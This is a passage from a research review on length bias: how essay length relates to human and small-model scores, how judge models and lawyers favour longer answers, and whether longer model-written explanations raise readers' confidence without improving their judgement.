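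It beat all four models. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa averaged over the eight questions. Nguyen and colleagues mainly compared two ways of combining trait scores, and the table uses each model's better result from the two.

| Scorer | Agreement with the final human score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.195 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.353 |
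| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.388 |
| Length only | 0.523 |

The two human markers agreed at 0.769. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the baseline has to see the whole batch of essays to find the shortest and longest. But the best model's score of 0.388 relied on the same kind of adjustment, and it fell to 0.361 when they fixed the adjustment in advance using 30 other essays. The baseline probably understates how well length can predict human scores, because one exceptionally long essay lowers the scores it gives all the others. A formula fitted to human scores would avoid this problem.

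In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, the models' scores also fell relative to the human markers' scores as essays got longer. When asked for a single overall score, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the shortest quarter of essays too high by 22% of the scale and the longest quarter too low by 7%. Asking the same model to score separate traits and rescaling the results reduced the difference between these two errors from 29% of the scale to 5%. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this pattern with the preference for longer answers that other researchers have found in large judge models.

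They warn that in a classroom "the students who write the most would be penalized the most." But a model can produce this pattern without responding to length at all. If human scores rise by $b_H$ points per word and the model's scores rise by $b_M$, then the model's error changes by

$$b_M - b_H$$

points per word. The result is negative whenever the model's scores rise less steeply than the markers' do. A program that gave every essay a 3 would overrate the short essays and underrate the long ones, because the markers gave the long ones higher scores. As Nguyen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, the small models make too little use of a cue that human scores follow closely. Whether pupils who write more would be treated unfairly depends on whether they deserved the markers' higher scores in the first place.

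These results shouldn't be extended to today's leading models. Nguyen and colleagues tested models that are tiny by current standards, and Kucia and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude so that others could reproduce their work.

Testing a leading model for length bias would be easier than testing human markers, because researchers wouldn't need to recruit hundreds of people or worry about tiring them. They could run the experiment proposed earlier by giving the model the concise, padded and developed versions of each essay, each in a separate conversation.

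## Length in judgements of text written by language models

Developers compare language models partly by having people or judge models assess the models' answers. A judge model is a language model that scores texts or chooses between them. Judge models are much cheaper than people. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one comparison at about 5 cents with GPT-4 and 75 cents with a person.

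A language model can produce a long answer almost as easily as a short one, so length is not evidence of fluency. Judges who favour longer answers must be responding to the content of the extra words or to length itself.

The first tests of judge models checked whether they preferred longer answers that added no information. In one, described by Saito and colleagues, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues lengthened list answers by repeating items and had judge models compare them with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the repetitive list higher more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

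GPT-4 still tended to prefer longer answers when the extra words weren't just repetition. Saito and colleagues had it compare answers that one small model gave to three writing tasks, including a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. The researchers point out that the longer answers may have been better.

### Lawyers comparing legal work

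In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The instructions varied six qualities together, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of pairs the answer meant to be better had more words. The lawyers chose that answer 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so a judge's agreement with that order is poor evidence that the judge recognises good legal work.

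The lawyers preferred the longer answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and how much longer it was hardly mattered. They chose the longer answer in 64.0% of the pairs closest in length and 65.7% of the pairs furthest apart, which differed by at least 962 words. By the earlier estimate, an SAT essay 300 words longer than another would score higher 98% of the time. The contrast makes sense if much of the link between length and score among students comes from differences in their skill, because one model wrote all the answers the lawyers compared.

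Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. The median comparison took under two minutes, and in half of the pairs one answer was at least 596 words longer than the other, more than most people can read in that time. But each lawyer compared the same three answers in three pairs, so they had already done some of the reading before the second and third comparisons.

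### Reversing the lengths

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000.

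The excellent answer won 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and 43.7% after it, so the lawyers came to slightly prefer the answer meant to be worse.

Yang and colleagues split the two win rates into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a part that doesn't, *Q*. They assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

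$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *Q*, and adding them removes *L*:

$$L = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{2} = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} \approx 0.133$$

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{before}} + p_{\text{after}}}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070$$

The excellent answers' original advantage over a coin toss was 20.3 percentage points. About 13.3 of those points, or 66%, were associated with length (*L*), and the other 7.0 were not (*Q*). If the two answers had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for *L* and 0.7 to 13.2 for *Q*.

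Yang and colleagues caution that *L* may reflect bias, better content or both. The model wrote the new answers from scratch rather than padding the old ones, and may have used the extra length for analysis that a lawyer would value. Selecting answers close to the target length could also have changed their quality.

A small addition to the equations shows how much this matters. Suppose that rewriting improved the weaker answer enough to cost the excellent one *d* points of its win rate, apart from any effect of length itself. The second equation becomes

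$$p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L - d$$

and the formula for *L* now gives the true length effect plus *d*/2, while the formula for *Q* gives the true value minus *d*/2. If *d* were 10 points, the true length effect would be 8.3 points instead of 13.3. If it were about 27 points, length itself would have had no effect at all. The error could also go the other way, because a model that has to fill 2,000 words may ramble, and then *L* would be too low.

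Padding the weaker answer without adding any points would separate these possibilities. Readers rewarded this kind of padding in the peer-review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, so some of *L* is probably bias.

### Judge models that reward filler and those that don't

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that based its choices only on length should choose the longer answer in both kinds, while one that based them on content should choose the complete answer over the cut one but show little preference between an answer and its expansion.

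The score for the expanded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| Judge model | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | +0.44 |

All five models chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour longer answers regardless of their content, while Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality.

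Fifty pairs are too few to detect small preferences reliably. If ties were rare, a judge with no preference could easily score as high as 0.28 or as low as −0.28 by chance. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured the expanded answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones may be noise. All five models are also well behind today's best, so the table is more useful as evidence that judge models can differ than as a guide to which one to use now.

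People would fall in the middle of this table. In the peer-review experiment, the padded review beat the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half, which is +0.28 on Soumik's scale. The comparison is rough because the texts and method were different, but it suggests that replacing people with a judge model could increase or reduce length bias.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. When the content was the same, four of the five favoured text with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of the same pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Longer answers often have more formatting, so a judge that seems to favour length may partly be responding to formatting.

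*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of judge models in several languages, compares the models' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 by 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. GPT-4o was neutral on length in Soumik's test, so even models in the same family may differ.

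As in the essay-scoring studies, weak judges can look fair because their verdicts are closer to random. *PRIMEAPE* found an average length bias of 4.7 points across all the judges, and 6.5 points without the three least valid ones.

Some researchers look only at pairs of answers that people rated as equal. When a judge model in *PRIMEAPE* picked a winner in such a pair, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports the same tendency for spoken answers in every model tested. A bias can most easily decide the result in these pairs, but tied answers aren't necessarily equal in quality. If longer answers are usually a little better, they may also be a little better in these pairs.

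A bias in close cases may not change which model ranks first. In *AudioJudge*, only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the bias helped all the models by similar amounts, so the judges' ranking of models still correlated with people's at more than 0.9. The bias is more likely to change the ranking when one model writes much more than the others, which is why some leaderboards report length-controlled win rates.

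Length may sometimes raise people's ratings more than a judge model's. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, asked for ways a donkey and a horse are alike. One answer described them at some length as companions for interstellar travel. Ten people rated its elaboration 3.88 out of 5 on average, while GPT-3.5 rated it 1. Lu and colleagues suggest that people tend to favour longer answers. However, they had defined elaboration as the amount of detail in an answer, so the people may just have been following the instructions.

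### When people preferred the shorter answer

Saito and colleagues wanted a measure of length bias that didn't treat every preference for a longer answer as a mistake. They used conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful reply, and checked how often a judge model agreed with them. People tended to choose longer replies too. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they chose the longer reply, but much less often when they chose the shorter one.

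The size of that drop is the measure:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{longer preferred}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shorter preferred}}$$

A language model's bias towards longer answers can be measured by comparing how often it agrees with people when they chose the longer answer and when they chose the shorter one. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees 100% of the time in the first case and 0% in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. A judge that picks at random agrees about 50% of the time in both, a gap of about zero. The gap was 32.8 points for GPT-4 and 42.8 for GPT-3.5.

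In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to models that judge answers to questions about images. They also calculated a corresponding gap for *informativeness*, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations, context or examples.

In one example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the name isn't visible. The other gave a name and falsely said that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge model chose the second answer, although the same model gave the correct reply when asked the question directly.

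GPT-4o's choices matched people's 85.3% of the time when people had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. The corresponding gap for length was 32.9 points. When Zou and colleagues used only pairs of similar length, the informativeness gap fell to 44.6 points, about three-quarters of its original size, so most of it can't have come from differences in length.

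The judges also made little use of the image, which they needed to check the claims. Without it, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

The accuracy gap can be large even for a judge with no length bias, because people's choices contain mistakes. If the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and people recognise the better answer 80% of the time regardless of length, they will choose the longer answer 68 times (64 of them correctly) and the shorter one 32 times (16 of them correctly). A perfect judge would therefore agree with them in 94% of the first group and 50% of the second, a gap of 44 points.

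This could account for much of the gap in Saito and colleagues' results. It is less likely to explain Zou and colleagues' informativeness result, although people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs in that benchmark. In the example, a perfect judge agrees with people half the time when they prefer the shorter answer, whereas GPT-4o agreed with them only 26.3% of the time. Zou and colleagues also corrected labelling errors by hand, so people's choices were probably more reliable than in the example.

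The informativeness figure for GPT-4o has a different problem, because Zou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to decide which answer was more informative. Its verdicts as a judge may match those labels partly because the same model made both. Other judges had large gaps too, including 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for a Llama model, so this can't fully explain GPT-4o's gap.

### Marking against an official answer

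The lawyers' preference for longer answers almost disappeared when they used a checklist. In half of the tasks, Yang and colleagues had them score each answer separately against criteria written by legal experts. The better answer, which was nearly always the longer one, scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The checklist may have stopped the lawyers from rewarding length, or the criteria may not have captured real differences in quality.

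Length and quality are easier to separate in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, where GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations had also written the answers. Each judge had the scoring guide, which included an official answer for 16 of the questions.

Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against about 230), but the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks.

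Both results can be true. For example, on a made-up question worth one mark for each of four points, a terse writer might use 50 characters per point and a wordy writer 115.

| Points covered | Terse writer | Wordy writer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 characters | 230 characters | 50% |
| 3 | 150 characters | 345 characters | 75% |
| 4 | 200 characters | 460 characters | 100% |

When a judge marks answers by two writers, one wordier than the other, each writer's longer answers get higher marks because they cover more points. The wordier writer's answers are 2.3 times as long on average, but both writers average 75% because the judge gives marks for points rather than length. Length is therefore a good guide to how much one writer's answer covers, but not to which writer is better.

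The explanation is sensible but doesn't fully account for the numbers. Across the six answers in the table, the rank correlation between length and mark is only 0.48, even though all the extra length is spent on new points. The real correlations were 0.60 or more, so something must have raised them. One possible cause is a blank answer sheet that the judges also marked, as a check. If the correlations include it, a question on which the other seven sheets all got full marks would have a correlation of 0.58 from the blank sheet alone. Another possibility is that Sonnet's longer answers did slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few, which would raise the median correlation without raising its average score much.

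The similar averages don't rule out a length bias either. Only two models wrote the answers, so length can't be separated from everything else that differs between them. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in content, a small bonus for length could have hidden it, and there are no human marks to check against. The best evidence against a large bonus is that Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort rose, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

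The official answer seems to have mattered most for reliable marking. Judges who had it gave much the same marks with or without the detailed criteria. When the researcher also removed the official answer, scores rose by 7.4 percentage points and the judges agreed less. A useful next test would be whether longer answers start to score higher when judges have neither. The essays in this study had no official answers, and none of the six writers' essays stood out, so the results are least informative about essays, where length has usually mattered most.

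A scoring guide doesn't always remove the link between length and a model's judgement. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judge models ranked and scored answers to medical questions. For answers to single questions, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher. For six-turn conversations, it was associated with a rank 3.00 places better.

These figures don't contradict the exam study. The medical analysis accounts for which model wrote each answer, so it compares each model's longer answers with its shorter ones, not wordy models with terse ones. This is like reading down one writer's column in the made-up example, where length and marks always rise together. A longer medical answer may cover more of what a patient or doctor needs to know.

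### When longer texts score lower

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Chinese writing that seem to reverse the usual pattern. Ten models wrote texts in 12 genres, from fiction to contracts. In the completion task they filled gaps in an existing text, in the guided task they followed an outline, and in the open task they had only a short description. Language models then scored several aspects of each text separately and combined the scores.

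Feng and colleagues argue from these results that longer isn't better. But their strongest negative correlation, −0.44, is for the length of the instructions in the guided task, not the length of the text the model wrote. The correlations for the model's text are weaker, and one is positive.

| Task | Instruction length and score | Text length and score | Text length and score, instruction length held constant |
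|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | −0.01 | +0.38 | +0.39 |
| Guided | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Open | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The last column adjusts for instruction length, using the partial correlation formula from the first section. Longer instructions led to longer texts (a correlation of 0.32 in the guided task) and also to lower scores, perhaps because they set more requirements. After the adjustment, the length of a guided text was almost uncorrelated with its score. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that writing more made the texts worse.

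A smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues is more convincing because it changed the texts directly. They repeated up to three paragraphs at different points in 50 texts, and the average score fell from 5.41 to 4.92 out of 10. Under another judging method, in which a model chose its own criteria, the average fell by 0.30. These judges handled crude padding much better than e-rater, which once gave top marks to an essay made of repeated paragraphs. The test doesn't cover subtler padding that restates a point in new words.

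Language models may also judge longer texts less accurately, whether or not their errors favour length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares four judge models on six collections of long texts. In three collections, accuracy generally fell as texts got longer. It did not in the other three, and in one of these some judges were more accurate on longer texts.

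The clearest cases of a preference for shorter texts come from rewriting. For *CLEAR* (2025), Huber and Niklaus asked language models to improve written arguments, including student essays, without telling them to cut anything. On average, the models shortened the essays by 5% to 37%, mostly by merging sentences. They lengthened only a collection of very short arguments, by about 40%. Language models also scored the texts for persuasiveness and coherence, and these scores rose after rewriting in nearly every case.

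Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time on average. They made the same choice for 66% of the texts, but they would have agreed on about 67% if each had picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random. They shared a general preference for the rewrites, but agreed on the exceptions no more often than chance would predict.

Huber and Niklaus didn't test whether the cuts caused the improvement. The models also changed the vocabulary, sentence structure and sometimes the layout, and the 79% includes the very short arguments that got longer. The models didn't always improve the reasoning when they improved the wording. One student essay claimed that self-driving cars could be confused by GPS trackers and drive down stairs, and the model neither explained the claim nor removed it.

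## Why long generated explanations can mislead

The language models that Huber and Niklaus tested could make an argument read better without making it sounder. This matters more when a model is used to generate an explanation of why an answer is correct or how something works, because people often ask for explanations of things they can't check themselves. They then judge the explanation partly by how it reads, and its length is easy to notice.

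An explanation can be good in at least four ways:

- It can be correct, meaning that its claims are true and its reasons support the answer.
- It can be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the model's answer.
- It can satisfy the reader.
- It can be useful, because it helps the reader decide or learn something.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from plausibility. Suppose an explanation convinces readers and accurately describes how system A reached its answer. If the same explanation is then attached to system B, which reaches its answer in a different way, readers will find it just as convincing, but it will no longer be faithful. The same argument applies to length. The word count doesn't change either, so it can't show by itself whether an explanation is faithful.

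### Three explanations of summer

Suppose someone asks a language model why summer in Europe is warmer than winter. A correct explanation can fit into 40 words:

> Earth spins on a tilted axis. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes more directly and days last longer. Both effects warm the ground. In December the northern half leans away and gets less heat.

A padded version makes the same points in 120 words:

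> This is an interesting question that many people have wondered about. To answer it, we need to think about the Earth and the Sun. Earth spins on a tilted axis. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes more directly and days last longer. Both effects warm the ground. In other words, the ground becomes warmer because of these two effects, which work together. In December the northern half leans away and gets less heat. Put simply, less heat arrives in December than in June. It is the tilt of the axis, and the way each half leans, that explains the difference. In summary, summer is warmer than winter because Earth spins on a tilted axis.

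This one also has 120 words, but it is wrong:

> Temperatures rise and fall in a regular yearly cycle because of Earth's orbit. Earth travels around the Sun along a slightly stretched circle called an ellipse, so its distance from the Sun changes during the year. In summer Earth reaches the part of its path nearest the Sun. Heat from any source grows stronger as you approach it, just as a campfire feels hotter from one metre away than from three. The ground and the oceans absorb this extra heat and pass it on to the air. In winter Earth moves to the far end of its path, where sunlight has spread out and weakened before it arrives.

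Earth is actually farthest from the Sun in early July. But much of the wrong explanation is true, including the parts about the ellipse and the campfire, and it has no obvious filler. A reader who didn't know the answer might well prefer it to the padded one.

### Longer explanations satisfy readers more

Much of the evidence on satisfaction comes from explanations written by people. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people to watch short animations of traffic and explain what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one measure of quality.

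Longer explanations scored higher. In one animation, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. The explanation "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" scored 2 out of 5, while a much longer one that mentioned the pedestrians, the stop and the sharp turn scored 4.78. The longer explanation covers more, so raters weren't necessarily responding to length itself. Two of the three ratings were for completeness and detail, which extra words often provide.

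The effect of length varied with the kind of explanation. Some explanations gave the car's purpose (it stopped to let people cross) and others gave a cause (people were waiting to cross). A third kind, called counterfactual, described what would have made the car act differently (with nobody there, it would have driven on). Counterfactual explanations were the longest, at about 25 words on average, but got the lowest ratings. Extra words also raised their ratings less than those of the other kinds.

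Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people tended to put less effort into the short explanations. If so, length was partly a sign of effort, which it can't be when a language model writes the explanation.

Readers can also find an explanation more satisfying when it includes material that explains nothing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes early experiments in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones restated the finding, and each kind appeared with and without superfluous neuroscience. People without advanced training preferred the versions with neuroscience. But Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* pointed out that those versions were also longer, which may have made them seem better.

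In a study of 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effect of length from that of irrelevant neuroscience (*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*). People found longer explanations more satisfying, and irrelevant neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. Length therefore accounts for some but not all of the appeal of the neuroscience versions. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other research in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained.

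The preference for length doesn't appear in every study. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate 15 question-answering systems, which explained their answers by selecting sentences from Wikipedia. They used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. Word count and sentence count formed their own group, separate from every human rating, including how much an explanation helped people judge the answer. This is weak evidence that length didn't matter, because each system had only five raters. One artificial system also returned every sentence it had received from ten articles, and this extreme case could hide a preference for moderately longer explanations.

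### More confidence without better judgement

A satisfied reader may still doubt the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured trust directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people answers and explanations generated by language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old) answered either multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history or short trivia questions.

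In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Every explanation came in three lengths and three degrees of stated certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version had about 9 words and gave no reason, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Every version gave the same answer to a given question.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. To see whether this helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC:

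$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

Here $N_r$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is a person's confidence in right answer *i*, and $C_j$ is their confidence in wrong answer *j*. The function *I* equals 1 when the right answer got the higher confidence and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the chance that a person is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

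The formula shows that a reader can become more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a long explanation adds ten points to the reader's confidence in every answer, right or wrong, each comparison between $C_i$ and $C_j$ stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. But their confidence may become less accurate. A reader who gives an average probability of 70% to answers that are right 55% of the time is 15 points too confident, and adding ten points would make that 25.

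The comparison between long and short explanations tests length better, because the 9-word versions also lacked a reason. The evidence that confidence rose is weaker in this comparison but still strong. The data were 25 times more likely if the two lengths differed in their effect than if they didn't, though this figure doesn't measure how large the rise was.

The low AUCs partly reflect the design, in which models stated high certainty about wrong answers as often as about right ones. This would have confused readers at any length. In a separate experiment, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations did slightly better, with AUCs of about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. It therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the ordinary explanations conveyed little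 of it.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" was therefore more informative than the roughly 80 extra words in GPT-3.5's long explanations. But it didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

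### When extra words help

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), González, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations taken from Wikipedia rather than written by a model. A system answered factual questions that people had typed into Google, and 525 participants decided whether to accept each answer. Half the answers were right. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

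The table shows how often they made the correct decision. Both kinds of explanation also included the system's confidence in its answer.

| What participants received | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 57.2% | |
| The answer and the system's confidence | 68.1% | |
| One sentence from Wikipedia as well | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| The whole passage as well | 70.4% | 77.6% |

On screen, the passage did slightly better than the single sentence, though the difference could be chance. It did clearly worse when spoken aloud. Readers can skip ahead or go back, but listeners had to listen to 30 to 40 seconds of speech. Nearly 65% of listeners called the passage too long, while more than 85% of readers thought it was the right length. Of the usable comments from people who heard the passage, 78% were requests for shorter answers.

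Cutting the number of words isn't always enough for listeners. González and colleagues also wrote one-sentence summaries that took as long to say as the Wikipedia sentence but covered more of the passage. Listeners made the correct decision 71.3% of the time with these summaries and 75.6% of the time with the Wikipedia sentence, and more of them complained about the length of the summaries. They may have needed time to take in each fact as well as to hear the words.

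The written passages didn't have the problem that Steyvers and colleagues found, probably because the extra words came from an outside source. A reader could compare the passage with the question and sometimes see that it didn't support the answer. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the model that chose the answer also wrote the explanation, so a longer one gave the reader more arguments for the answer but no independent evidence. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this difference should matter to anyone deciding how long to make an explanation.

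Outside evidence helps only if the reader checks that it is relevant. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a passage that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar but said nothing about adoption. Plausible but irrelevant explanations like this accounted for 60% to 65% of participants' errors.

Readers can miss errors in short texts too. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024), 160 people read search answers of up to three sentences. Some answers contained factual errors or gave only one point of view, but this seemed to have little effect on how useful people found the answers. A word limit would therefore not make readers more critical.

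### Feeling helped and being helped

Whenever responses included the system's confidence or an explanation, at least 80% of González and colleagues' participants found them helpful, but the share of correct decisions ranged from 68% to 78%. About half found the answer alone helpful. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor way to choose between two fairly good ones.

People's ratings of a decision aid can even conflict with how well they decide when using it. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people trusted one aid more and rated it more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with another. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Bilgic and Mooney's related distinction between explanations that persuade people to accept a recommendation and those that help them choose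 well. Persuasive explanations make people overestimate an option, and people soon lose confidence in the system when the option disappoints them.

Nunes and colleagues gave 30 people information about service providers, either as a table of detailed trust scores or as written explanations containing only part of that information. People assessed the providers equally well with either format but preferred the table. They may have liked its layout rather than its completeness, so the study doesn't show that they wanted more information.

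Learning is harder to measure than a single decision because the researcher has to remove the explanation and ask a new question. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research on simple decision systems in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict a system's behaviour better than causal ones did. In the driving study, raters liked counterfactual explanations least. Nobody tested whether those explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, but if they did, choosing explanations by satisfaction would have discarded the most instructive kind.

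To test the effect of length, researchers would randomly give people a short or a long version of the same generated explanation, then later ask them new questions without letting them see it. As in the essay experiment proposed earlier, some long versions should be padded and others developed. Repetition may help a learner remember points, even though it adds nothing for a judge who is counting them. The researchers would also have to record reading time, since people with the longer text might learn more because they spent longer on the subject.

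### Explanations as examples for a model

Explanations can also help language models answer questions. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four models six solved examples before each new question, with or without an explanation of each solution. The table shows the average share of new questions the models answered correctly, with the average explanation length in brackets.

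| Task | No explanation | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.1% | 75.3% (51 words) | 79.9% (39) | 78.0% (30) | 77.3% (44) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4% | 71.1% (60) | 70.1% (23) | 60.8% (27) | 72.6% (11) |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% (61) | 80.1% (42) | 81.4% (39) | |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% (60) | 90.0% (44) | 91.6% (34) | |
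| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% (68) | 65.0% (61) | 65.4% (44) | |
| Maths word problems | 72.4% | 69.0% (88) | 76.8% (72) | 76.5% (48) | |

The models' own explanations were the longest on every task and never gave the best result. On the sentence task, people's 11-word explanations did best. Dhaini and colleagues found no clear relationship between an explanation's length and its value as an example.

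The comparison doesn't isolate length, because the writer and the instructions also change from column to column. For instance, the models' own explanations had to follow a three-step format. On the sentence task, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had to write exactly one sentence without giving away the answer, which may be why their short explanations did badly there.

In another, more informative experiment, they kept the solved examples but paired each one with an explanation written for a different example from the same task, which left the typical length much the same. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points. If the models had benefited only from seeing more text, the swap should have made little difference.

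### Length and faithfulness

In the study of trust, the models chose an answer first and then explained it in response to a second prompt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model that has committed to an answer may generate whatever text best supports it. If so, asking for more detail would produce more supporting arguments rather than a fuller account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers also mention training on human preferences as a possible cause of overconfident explanations.

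It is hard to check whether longer explanations are more faithful, because the available tests don't agree. Dhaini and colleagues used two tests. In the first, the model edits its explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. The second averages three scores, including one for whether the model indicates that it lacks enough information after five key words are removed. The two tests disagreed on about half of the explanations, as often as two coin tosses would.

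Length itself might also affect scores on the key-word test. Removing five words cuts an eighth of the 40-word explanation of summer but only a twenty-fourth of the padded one, which repeats its main point several times in slightly different words. A model could more easily work out the answer from what remained of the padded version, which would then score as less faithful even though the padding doesn't change how the model reached its answer. Researchers who want to study length and faithfulness should first check their test on padded copies of the same explanations.

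### Length of written reasoning

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can change the answer. Dhaini and colleagues tested the four models with and without a request to think step by step before answering. With the request, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% on the maths problems and from 52% to 81% on the logic questions, but stayed at 76% on the common-sense questions. Writing out the steps helps most on questions that need several steps.

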